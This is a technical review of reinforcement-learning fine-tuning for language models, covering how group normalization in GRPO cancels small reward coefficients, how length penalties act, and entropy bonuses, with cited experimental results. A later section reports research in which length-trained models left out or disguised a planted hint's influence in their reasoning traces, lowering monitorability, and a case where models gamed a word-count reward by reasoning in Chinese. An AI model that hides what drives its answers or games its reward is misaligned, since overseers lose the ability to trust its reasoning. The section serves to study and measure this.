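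The best method prompts the model to write incorrect solutions and puts two of them into each group of eight. Replacing only the final result of a correct solution with a wrong one also makes the rewards vary, but it penalizes sound reasoning. Adding imaginary zero rewards to the group gives every real answer the same positive advantage, so training reinforces whatever the model already writes. The restored signal therefore has to contain information about what makes an answer wrong.

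Plain GRPO still improved the larger model by three points on this supposedly saturated data. A model can solve a prompt in all eight attempts without being certain to solve it again. If its true success rate on a prompt is 90%, it will pass all eight attempts 43% of the time. Some groups during training must therefore have contained both successes and failures.

The method also worked when only part of the data was saturated. When at least 40% of the data was saturated, requesting wrong answers raised the average by 1.8 to 3.1 points over plain GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the gain was only 0.7 points, and half-exploratory groups scored 17.4, compared with 25.0 for plain GRPO.

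*ExTra* instead gives correct answers a bonus for differing from earlier correct ones. It adds the bonus after group normalization, because adding it earlier would change the group's mean and standard deviation and could weaken or distort the effect of the correctness reward. When every answer in a group is correct, the bonus is then the only source of advantage. Used alone, the bonus raised average single-attempt accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1% and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%.

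### Choosing an option

The first step is to log the shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, since they need different remedies. The second is to measure the KL penalty's gradient share and the cosine between its gradient and the reward gradient. You also need a score that the policy has not been trained on, such as human ratings or a stronger checker. Finally, you need a measure of variety, such as pass@16, which is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

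| What you observe | What to try first | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises while the independent score falls | Keep the penalty, return to an earlier checkpoint and consider a larger β | Whether the two scores rise together again |
| Many groups are mixed, the KL gradient opposes the reward gradient, and the independent score is still rising | Lower β | Independent score and pass@16 |
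| Lowering β doesn't help, and a recent checkpoint does well on the independent score | Reset the reference to that checkpoint | Total divergence from the original model |
| The reward is hard to exploit, and a trial branch with β = 0 stays stable | Remove the penalty | Answer format, independent score and pass@16 |
| Most groups are all correct, but harder prompts are available | Add the harder prompts, or filter if you can afford the extra generation | Prompts generated per usable group |
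| Most groups are all correct, and no harder prompts are available | Try requested wrong answers in a short branch, or stop | Whether the independent score improves |
| Most groups are all wrong | Use easier prompts or more samples before changing β | Share of mixed groups |

A KL gradient share of one half isn't enough reason by itself to lower β, because the share is one half when a run has reached the balance between reward and penalty. If the independent score and variety are both good at that point, the penalty can stay.

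A proper test of a reset compares four branches from the same checkpoint: one unchanged, one with a new reference, one with a cleared optimizer state, and one with both changes. If clearing the optimizer state alone restores progress, the old reference can stay and keep limiting the total drift.

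## Small reward terms under group normalization: why a lower coefficient may not help

Standard GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss, outside the calculation of advantages, so halving β halves the penalty's gradient. Length penalties, format bonuses and many other terms are instead added to the reward, where GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel their coefficients.

### How the coefficient cancels

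Suppose every answer in a group earns the same main reward C, and the rest of the reward is λ times a score s that differs between answers. The group's mean is then $C + \lambda\bar s$ and its standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_s$, so

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{(C + \lambda s_i) - (C + \lambda \bar s)}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Neither C nor λ appears in the result. For a penalty, the signs flip and nothing else changes.

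If four correct answers have penalty scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their rewards run from 0.98 down to 0.92 with λ = 0.1, and from 0.998 down to 0.992 with λ = 0.01. Group normalization gives them the same advantages in both cases. If the answer with the smallest penalty is instead wrong, it loses its main reward of 1, and the advantages then depend on λ.

| Penalty score | All correct, λ = 0.1 | All correct, λ = 0.01 | First answer wrong, λ = 0.1 | First answer wrong, λ = 0.01 |
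|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.34 | +1.34 | −1.731 | −1.732 |
| 0.4 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.625 | +0.582 |
| 0.6 | −0.45 | −0.45 | +0.577 | +0.577 |
| 0.8 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +0.529 | +0.573 |

When one of the four answers in the group is wrong, lowering the coefficient λ reduces the effect of the small reward term. After normalization, the rewards of the best and worst of the three correct answers differ by 0.096 at λ = 0.1 and by 0.009 at λ = 0.01. When all four answers are correct, the gap between the same two answers is 1.79 at either setting.

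The coefficient cancels only when the main rewards are equal, whether they are high or low. If all four answers had failed, the advantages would again be ±1.34 and ±0.45, and training would push the model toward whichever wrong answer had the smallest penalty.

The code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so λ doesn't cancel exactly. But with a constant of 10⁻⁶, λ would have to fall to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ before these advantages halved. Setting λ to zero removes them. Anyone who lowers λ step by step to test whether the term matters could therefore see no change until they set it to zero.

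The main rewards don't have to be exactly equal either. If they have standard deviation $\sigma_M$ within the group and are uncorrelated with the score, the auxiliary part of the advantage has standard deviation

$$\frac{\lambda\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_s^2}}$$

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive a version that allows for correlation. While the main rewards vary a lot, the expression is nearly proportional to λ. As their variation disappears, it approaches one. (Adam rescales a lone auxiliary gradient in much the same way.)

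We can roughly forecast when a small penalty takes over by assuming groups of 16, equally hard prompts and normally distributed penalty scores. In an all-correct group, the average absolute advantage from the penalty is then about 0.8. Averaged over all groups, these all-correct groups contribute 0.15 at a 90% success rate, compared with 0.51 from correctness. At 95% the penalty contributes slightly more than correctness (0.35 versus 0.31), and at 99% it contributes far more (0.68 versus 0.07). Lowering λ weakens the penalty in mixed groups but doesn't change these figures.

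### A collapse at every coefficient

The most detailed experiments on this effect are in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Wang, an independent researcher, reports 74 training runs and describes them as preregistered, having committed hashes of the predictions to a public file before the corresponding runs finished.

The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which an agent has up to 50 steps and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The auxiliary reward was λ times the change in that score since the previous step. These rewards add up to at most λ over an episode, so with the usual λ of 0.1, their total was at most 1% of the reward for success.

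Early in training, all four attempts in a group often fail, and then all the variation in reward comes from the small terms. Training then pushes the agent toward situations it can predict. The agent succeeds less often, so more groups fail entirely. The ALFWorld runs ended with perfect predictions, episodes that lasted the full 50 steps and no successes. The paper's title alludes to the old puzzle of why a creature that minimizes surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

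Wang ran the 4-billion-parameter model with λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 0% or 1%. The advantages in all-failed groups peaked at magnitudes between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend across λ. Values that large are possible because the software normalizes over every step of all four attempts, up to 200 samples at once. Of the study's 74 runs, eleven combined this reward with ordinary normalization and collapsed, and most of the others were baselines, controls and variants.

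Further runs changed one factor at a time. The success rates are for the 4-billion-parameter model over 140 games, all from the same random seed. The margin of error is roughly eight points, except near zero.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward added | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
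| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-failed groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately | 27.9% |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse. It didn't make the prediction reward useful, though, since the run without that reward did at least as well.

Results from other algorithms support the same diagnosis. Training collapsed with a variant that groups individual steps but still divides by each group's standard deviation. With the same reward, it did not collapse under PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++, none of which divides by a group's standard deviation. REINFORCE++ does normalize, but over the whole batch. RLOO and REINFORCE++ both ended several points below their own baselines, so the prediction reward may still have lowered their performance.

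Wang found no way to rescue a collapsed policy. Gradually lowering λ to zero failed when the decline began before λ reached zero. The policy did not recover even after about 30 more steps with almost no prediction reward. When the division was switched off 70 steps after a collapse, success stayed at zero for all 11 later checkpoints. A faster schedule, which removed the prediction reward while the agent was still improving, avoided the collapse.

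Wang's rule warns of collapse when the policy's entropy has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 0.95, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then tested the rule on three others. It gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Three collapses are too few to estimate how reliable the rule is, and the thresholds are specific to this reward. More generally, an auxiliary score close to its maximum while the main reward is low is a warning sign.

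### How far the evidence goes

The difference between 0.7% and 52.9% is far too large to be sampling noise, but most of the runs that test the mechanism used a single seed. All of these runs used Qwen3 models, one software framework and a quarter of the usual ALFWorld training budget. The work has only one author, and replication by another group would help.

The sweep over λ also doesn't separate the effect of the prediction reward from that of the penalty for invalid actions. The agents lost 0.1 for each invalid action, and at λ = 0.01 this penalty could have outweighed the prediction reward, which would also have kept advantages large. Wang logged only batch averages of each term, which aren't enough to determine how much each contributed to the amplified advantages. The baselines had the same penalty and never collapsed, which suggests that the prediction reward caused the collapse.

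The prediction reward can cause this failure even when the main rewards in a group aren't identical. A second environment, the simulated shop WebShop, grades purchases on a continuous scale, so strictly all-failed groups don't form. In its smaller version, the prediction reward still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division from the normalization brought it back to 59.4%.

Amplification alone doesn't always lead to collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, success on ALFWorld's validation games fell to 23.4%, against 49.5% for the baseline, but the agent did not get stuck at zero. The agent had no way to earn more of a random reward, whereas a policy can learn to reduce a length penalty or increase a confidence bonus.

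Moving the prediction signal from the reward to the loss avoids the normalization. Wang did this with an auxiliary cross-entropy loss that trained the 4-billion-parameter model to write the correct predictions. Success averaged 59.5% across three seeds, compared with 44.1% for the baselines. The improvement seems to have come from the extra updates, perhaps acting as a regularizer, rather than from the content of the predictions. On the first seed, training on the correct predictions gave 68.6% success, while two placebos, predictions shuffled between contexts and strings of random vocabulary, gave 81.4% and 87.1%. A placebo also beat the correct predictions on the second seed.

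The loss isn't automatically safe either. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three seeds trained on correct predictions ended at zero, while the third reached 85.0%. Rerunning one of the failed seeds with half the loss weight gave 65.1% in the validation games. This is only one run, but it fits the expectation that lowering a coefficient helps when normalization can't cancel it.

### The same algebra on solved prompts

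Wang's ALFWorld collapses came from groups that failed. Groups that succeed matter more when the main objective is saturated, and two other papers describe the cancellation in those groups.

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the text that a reasoning model writes after reaching its final answer. The paper shows, by the same steps as above, that the penalty's coefficient disappears from the advantage in an all-correct group. Yet the coefficient still mattered when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO. With 0.0002 per token instead of 0.0005, the accuracy gain was 4.0% higher and the cut in length was 4.4% smaller.

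These results are compatible because a run also contains mixed groups. The redundant text averaged about 1,400 tokens at the start, so the two coefficients subtracted about 0.28 and 0.70 from the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Penalties that large have considerable influence in mixed groups. A coefficient can therefore appear to work well early in a run and lose its effect as all-correct groups become more common.

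Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, train models without reference answers by rewarding agreement with the majority answer. They add a small bonus, with λ = 0.1, for properties of the reasoning such as the model's confidence. Agreeing with the majority is worth 2 more than disagreeing, and the bonus can change a reward by at most 0.05, so it can never rank a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one. But when the whole group agrees, λ approximately cancels in group normalization, as they note, so limiting the size of an auxiliary reward does not limit its influence on training.

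This influence may be welcome in their setting, since the bonus is meant to separate answers that the main reward can't. But it makes their results harder to interpret. Their best bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 25.5% to 27.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while a control with random scores reached 26.0%. The confidence interval for the difference between the bonus and the control just includes zero. Gwak and Ritter acknowledge that part of the gain could come from having any reward variation at all in unanimous groups.

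### What the remedies do to the numbers

The published remedies differ in which groups they change, as the table below shows for the four-answer example. In each cell, the first number is for λ = 0.1 and the second for λ = 0.01. The middle columns give the largest advantage that the penalty produces. The last column gives the gap between the correct answers with scores of 0.4 and 0.8 when the first answer is wrong.

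| Method | All correct | All wrong | Gap in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.34 / 1.34 | 1.34 / 1.34 | 0.096 / 0.009 |
| No division | 0.03 / 0.003 | 0.03 / 0.003 | 0.04 / 0.004 |
| Dropping zero-variance groups | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.096 / 0.009 |
| Separate normalization, no weights | 1.34 / 1.34 | 1.34 / 1.34 | 1.79 / 1.79 |
| Separate normalization, then weights | 0.13 / 0.013 | 0.13 / 0.013 | 0.18 / 0.018 |
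| Main reward multiplied by 1 − λs | 1.34 / 1.34 | 0 / 0 | 0.098 / 0.009 |

**Removing the division** is the simplest change, and it makes the penalty proportional to λ everywhere. Wang's results favour it, but it did badly in another experiment. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76.3% of the time, compared with 0% without the division. Accuracy on the calls was almost unchanged (29.3% without the division, 30.2% with it).

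Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the scale of the rewards may also have contributed. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format reward was small in mixed groups and was not amplified in the others. If so, the same amplification that ruined Wang's agents allowed this model to learn the format. When a model must learn from a small reward, that reward needs a larger coefficient once the division is removed.

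The change also weakens the correctness signal on nearly solved prompts. This makes a KL penalty in the loss relatively stronger, so β is worth retuning at the same time. If almost every group in the batch is all-correct, Adam can enlarge the small remaining gradient again.

Dropping zero-variance groups removes the auxiliary reward in exactly the groups where λ would cancel. Chang and colleagues adopt DAPO's filter, which does this, for that reason. Their DAPO runs learned much faster than their GRPO runs, but they credit another part of DAPO for that, so the comparison is weak evidence about the filter's effect. In Wang's experiment, dropping the all-failed groups discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step, and the resulting agent scored 40.7%, close to the baseline.

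The filter has to use only the main reward. If it used the total reward, differences in the penalty scores would make it keep every group it should discard.

**Normalizing each reward separately** means computing one advantage for correctness and another for the penalty, then adding them. This mainly preserves distinctions that are lost when the summed reward is normalized. For example, with two pass/fail rewards and two answers, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Separate normalization gives larger advantages in the second case.

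Whether this helps with cancellation depends on where the coefficient is applied. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) proposes a version called MRN that adds the normalized advantages without weights. A coefficient inside the reward then cancels in every group, including mixed ones. In the mixed group above, the wrong answer gets −0.39 and the correct answer with a penalty score of 0.8 gets −0.76, so training would discourage the correct answer more.

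In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, MRN nevertheless raised accuracy over GRPO by 0.4 to 2.1 points on three image-classification datasets. Those tests used two rewards, one for correctness and one for format. A format reward is pass/fail, so it has no variation left to normalize once every answer passes, whereas a length penalty rarely stops varying. More generally, Wang argues that the danger from an auxiliary reward depends on whether it still varies within groups once the main reward doesn't.

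GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies the weights after normalizing. In the all-correct group, a weight of 0.1 then gives a largest advantage of 0.13, so the coefficient works again. But GDPO has one more step, which divides all the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. If a fraction f of the groups is mixed and the two rewards are uncorrelated, the auxiliary part ends up with a standard deviation of about

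$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{f + w^2}}$$

where w is the weight. With w = 0.1 this is 0.14 when half the groups are mixed, 0.71 when 1% are, and 1 when none are. As long as some groups are mixed, the last step scales both rewards equally and w still sets the balance between them. When no groups are mixed, w cancels just as λ did. Weighted separate normalization therefore postpones the problem without removing it.

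Normalizing the penalty within each group also discards the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so trivial differences influence training as much as large ones.

On tool calling, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO (32.8% against 30.2%) and produced the correct format more often (80.7% against 76.3%). Wang's version, which capped the prediction reward's contribution at λ, did worse than the baseline on both seeds (27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7%). That fits the calculation, since the cap weakened the amplified reward enough to avoid a collapse, but the reward still acted in every failed group.

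Lowering a reward's weight can also have little effect for a reason unrelated to normalization. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a correctness reward and a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, under either GRPO or GDPO. On the AIME competition problems, the rate changed clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to staying short being much easier than being right, so the model learns it first at almost any weight.

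**Multiplying the main reward by the auxiliary one** protects failed answers. A wrong answer with a reward of zero stays at zero whatever its length, so an all-failed group produces no auxiliary signal. Li, Lou and colleagues use this form in their method GR³, where an answer of length ℓ in a group with average length $\bar\ell$ gets

$$R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Multiplication solves only part of the problem, which remains in groups where every answer is correct. Suppose four correct answers have 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 times the average length. With α = 0.33, the value that GR³ uses for maths, their advantages are +1.43, +0.35, −0.53 and −1.25. With α ten times smaller, they are +1.35, +0.44, −0.46 and −1.33. Li, Lou and colleagues prove that correct answers of above-average length get negative advantages in such groups however small α is, so they filter these groups out.

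With an additive length penalty, task reward fell at every coefficient tested. GR³ scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 57.1% for GRPO, and used 28% fewer tokens.

When the main reward is pass/fail, multiplying the auxiliary reward by it is the same as giving the auxiliary reward only for correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested that condition together with GDPO. AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

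Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, combine two of the remedies. They multiply a quality score by a measure of how much an answer differs from the others in its group, and they drop the division because they say it amplifies noise in continuous rewards. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 55.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 48.7% with GRPO. It also averaged 5.5 distinct responses per prompt, compared with 2.1. Because the comparison tests both changes together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

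Multiplying the main reward by a penalty factor works only if the main reward is never negative. If a wrong answer earns −1, a factor of 0.6 turns that into −0.6 and a factor of 0.9 into −0.9, so the more heavily penalized answer gets the higher reward. Many setups score wrong answers at −1 and would need to score them at 0 for this remedy to make sense.

### Choosing between them

The choice depends on what the auxiliary reward should do once a prompt is solved. If it should do nothing, filtering on the main reward solves the problem directly, as long as there is enough compute for the extra generation. If it should act as a weak tie-breaker between correct answers, removing the division is the better first try, because the coefficient then controls the auxiliary reward's strength. If it should never influence failed answers, it can be made conditional on success, in combination with one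 of the other two methods.

You can test whether lowering λ will help before you train. To do this, you can run the reward and advantage code on three made-up groups, one all-correct, one all-wrong and one mixed, at two values of λ a factor of ten apart. If the advantages in the all-correct and all-wrong groups are the same at both values, lowering λ won't change what the model learns from them. During training, you can log the standard deviation of each reward component within groups, because batch averages don't show which component produces most of the advantage.

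## Length penalties after accuracy levels off

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Long traces are slow and expensive, so many teams add a length penalty to the reward. They often intend the penalty to take over training once accuracy levels off, but the traces can then change in unwanted ways while accuracy stays flat.

### Penalizing length only when accuracy allows it

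Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, propose a method called Short-RL with three activation rules. First, length affects the reward of correct answers only. Second, a correct answer that is at most 200 tokens longer than the shortest correct answer to the same prompt gets a full bonus of 0.5. Past that margin, the bonus falls in proportion to the extra length and reaches −0.5 for the longest correct answer. Third, the length term is active only while

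$$\text{acc} \ge \text{acc}_{\max} - 0.05$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in the current batch and acc_max is the highest share so far. (The 200 tokens and the 0.05 are the settings for their logic task.)

The third rule can apply the penalty while accuracy is still rising. A run whose batches score 20%, 24% and 29% passes the test every time, and the penalty switches off only if the next batch scores below 24%. In practice the rule still delayed the penalty, because accuracy fluctuated early in training and the penalty was often off.

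Under the second rule, the length penalty can stop affecting training. With GRPO, if every answer in a group is correct and within 200 tokens of the shortest, all the rewards are equal and the length term has no gradient. When Yuan and colleagues reduced this 200-token margin to zero, answers became even shorter, but accuracy fell.

They tested Short-RL on logic puzzles, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and on three existing maths training setups. They also tested a two-stage method that first trains without a penalty, then adds the length reward used for the model Kimi k1.5. Each cell gives average accuracy and the length of the trained model's answers in tokens.

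| Setup | No penalty | Penalty in a second stage | Short-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79%, 2,632 | 82%, 763 | 93%, 535 |
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 47.2%, 3,072 | 46.8%, 1,678 | 48.0%, 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (maths) | 43.0%, 840 | 43.3%, 621 | 42.9%, 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason (maths) | 42.2%, 791 | 42.8%, 601 | 43.9%, 620 |

Short-RL also made training take less compute. Averaged over the whole run, answers were 40% shorter on the logic task and 11% to 33% shorter on maths. The two-stage method can't save any compute during its first stage.

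The 14-point gain on logic is large. The maths differences are small enough to be noise. DeepScaleR's improvement on AIME 2024, from 26.7% to 30.0%, is one extra problem out of 30. The two-stage column is more useful for seeing what a penalty does late in training, because it compares a model before and after the penalty. Answers became 24% to 71% shorter, and accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +3 points.

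Applying the Kimi reward from the start of the logic runs quickly made answers very short and accuracy unstable. Restricting the penalty to correct answers prevented the worst of this, even without the other two rules. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) calls the reason an open question. Presumably, part of the reason is that a wrong answer then earns no extra reward for being short.

### Whether the penalty itself costs accuracy

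*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) makes the length penalty depend on the prompt. Its method, GRPO-λ, ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers and penalizes length only in the top 20% (λ is this fraction). The other groups get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. Dai, Liu and Si trained Qwen3-8B with this method and, for comparison, with a plain length penalty on the correct answers in every group. With the plain penalty, accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps.

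| | Qwen3-8B before training | Plain penalty, stopped early | Plain penalty, full run | GRPO-λ, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.1% | 71.9% | 32.1% | 74.4% |
| Length, five benchmarks | 100% | 55% | 10% | 53% |

The third column shows that an easy benchmark can hide a large loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, the model used 90% fewer tokens and lost less than one point of accuracy, but on the harder AIME problems it lost more than half its accuracy.

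Dai and colleagues attribute the collapse to shortening answers before the model is good enough. Another likely cause is that their baseline kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), the source of the baseline's reward formula, Arora and Zanette deliberately left out this division because it cancels the penalty's coefficient when every answer in a group is correct. When they put it back as a test, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Without it, their 7-billion-parameter model used 30% fewer tokens on the MATH test problems and lost one point of accuracy.

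GRPO-λ also keeps the division, but it limits how many groups receive the penalty, and this limit still works when the coefficient has cancelled. Because it ranks groups relative to the rest of the batch, the best fifth receive the penalty even in a bad batch.

In *DLER*, NVIDIA's Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the problem lies in the optimization. They use a simple penalty that gives a score of zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. When they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with standard GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. When they normalized advantages over the whole batch instead of each group, accuracy recovered after about 100 steps, to roughly three points above GRPO at a similar length. They then added two of DAPO's changes, the looser update limit and the filter for zero-variance groups. With all three changes, answers across five benchmarks were 69%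 shorter than the original model's, and accuracy was slightly higher on every benchmark.

They also tried three more elaborate penalties with the same recipe. These moved the model along the tradeoff between length and accuracy without improving it. That supports their argument, although the recipe didn't prevent every drop in accuracy. Nemotron, a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME when they trained it on public data. Merging part of the weight change back into the original model recovered the lost accuracy and kept most of the reduction in length.

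A badly chosen length penalty can lower accuracy by itself, even before accuracy levels off. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a GRPO run on the small model Llama-3.2-1B that subtracted 0.005 per token from the reward of every answer, right or wrong. By step 50, the average answer to a GSM8K problem had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average total reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. The coefficient was too large from the first step, when accuracy still had room to improve. Better optimization would not have fixed this, because the reward itself favoured the shorter, less accurate answers.

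### What a flat accuracy curve can hide

The relation between length and correctness may start to change before accuracy drops. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tracked the correlation between the two within each group of answers. It started negative, meaning shorter answers were more often correct and there was padding to remove. Under a constant penalty it drifted toward zero, and a larger coefficient made accuracy fall faster. A correlation above zero would mean the model needs the extra length.

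This warning sign is easy to log, but the correlation is undefined in an all-correct group because correctness doesn't vary. As training saturates, fewer groups contribute to it. Computing it on a fixed set of harder prompts avoids the problem.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in how the answers are distributed. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models that differed only in the method and strength of length control. Accuracy typically peaked at a medium length. On AIME 2024, a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000. But the accuracy of the most common answer kept rising with length even where average accuracy had levelled off. A model trained to give shorter answers can therefore match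 the original on single answers but do worse when users sample many answers and choose the most common one.

Safety researchers worry most about how length penalties change the trace itself. People and monitoring programs read traces to find out why a model did something, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect this to become harder. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether length penalties have this effect on two Qwen3 models and Olmo3-7B. They used three kinds of length pressure: a hard limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than the other answers in the group.

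The first measure, faithfulness, is how much a model's trace helps a second model predict the first one's answers to similar questions. It fell in 11 of 15 settings. Most of that loss came from the trained models answering less consistently, which no trace could make up for. In one diabetes-prediction task, Olmo3-7B gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time before training with a medium length target and 83.5% of the time afterward, though it still named blood glucose as the deciding factor in its traces.

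Shortening traces didn't always reduce faithfulness. The group-relative reward cut trace length by 65% on Qwen3-8B, and faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. It cut trace length by 75% on Qwen3-4B, and faithfulness fell from 32.7% to 23.0%.

The second measure, monitorability, scores from 0 to 1 how well a model given only the trace can detect that a planted cue changed the answer. When the cue was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its base model, even with traces up to 70% shorter. When the cue was misleading information in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer, most models lost 0.1 or less, but those with the tightest target, 512 tokens, lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

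Their reading of the traces shows how the cue's influence disappears from the written reasoning. With the tightest target, Qwen3-8B ignored the cue in 40% of the traces that led to the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument. The share of traces that did this rose from 11% to 37%, and a keyword search would count them as honest because they mention the cue.

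Earlier results are also mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks, while MacDermott and colleagues found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect, although their models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese.

None of these disclosure results shows that the harm begins after saturation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare finished models with their base models, so the difference reflects all of training, including practice on maths problems. *DLER* has the most direct evidence on timing, but only for length. As training went on, prompts with all 16 answers correct rose to nearly 40% of the batch, and answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the allowed length. When Liu and colleagues filtered out those prompts and the ones with all 16 answers wrong, answers grew longer again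 and used the available budget.

They conclude that the model had overfitted to easy prompts. The mechanism is not obvious, because all-correct groups have equal rewards and should contribute no reward gradient. The batch normalization may be the cause. If the program averages advantages over tokens, long failed answers pull the average below zero, and subtracting it gives every answer in an all-correct group a small positive advantage. Training would then reinforce the short answers that the model already gives to easy prompts.

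Yuan and colleagues isolate a late length penalty in their two-stage runs, but they measure only accuracy and length, and accuracy may still have been rising when the first stage ended. The early-stopped model of Dai and colleagues produced outputs half as long at the same benchmark accuracy. But it was trained on problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in only two to six of eight attempts, so its flat benchmark scores don't imply that the main objective had saturated.

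### Checking a finished run

You can find out what changed in a particular model after accuracy levelled off by comparing the checkpoint where that happened with the final one. To separate the length penalty's effect from that of further training, you can also train a branch from the earlier checkpoint for the same number of steps without the penalty.

| Check | How to run it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
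| Length | Median trace length, separately for easy and hard problems | Hard problems lose as large a share as easy ones |
| Accuracy | Hardest available benchmark, for single answers and for the most common of 16 | Either falls while the usual benchmark stays flat |
| Consistency | Ten answers to each question | The most common answer becomes less common |
| Disclosure | Plant a misleading hint, keep the answers that switch to it, and count traces that give it as the reason | The rate falls |
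| Refusals | The same harmful and borderline requests, with explained and unexplained refusals counted separately | The total or the mix shifts |
| Shortcuts | Tedious tasks, such as finding one misspelling in a long text or returning a whole file after a small edit | The model skims, or leaves out parts it should have copied |

Arora and Zanette's length penalty had a healthy effect on their 7-billion-parameter model, shortening responses more on easy problems than on hard ones. Compared with training without a penalty, it saved 77% of the tokens on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME.

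The disclosure check needs the most care. The hint should be in the same place in every prompt, and a trace that mentions the hint and then claims to set it aside shouldn't count. With 200 hint-following answers per checkpoint and a disclosure rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about five percentage points, so a ten-point drop is barely detectable.

Comparing traces of similar length from the two checkpoints can also help explain the gap in disclosure. If the gap disappears, the shift toward shorter traces probably accounts for it, and a looser length target may be enough. If the gap remains, the model has changed what it writes at a given length, and the earlier checkpoint is safer wherever people rely on reading the traces.

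## Entropy bonuses: why one coefficient rarely suits a whole run

For a single token choice, the entropy that an entropy bonus rewards is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. Training logs usually show the average over all tokens. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 95/5 choice 0.20 and a 99.5/0.5 choice 0.03.

Training can fail from too little entropy or too much. In entropy collapse, the policy writes nearly the same answer every time, right or wrong, so most groups have zero variance. In entropy explosion, probability spreads over so many tokens that answers become repetitive or incoherent. A coefficient that prevents collapse at one point in a run can cause an explosion at another.

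### Why reward training lowers entropy

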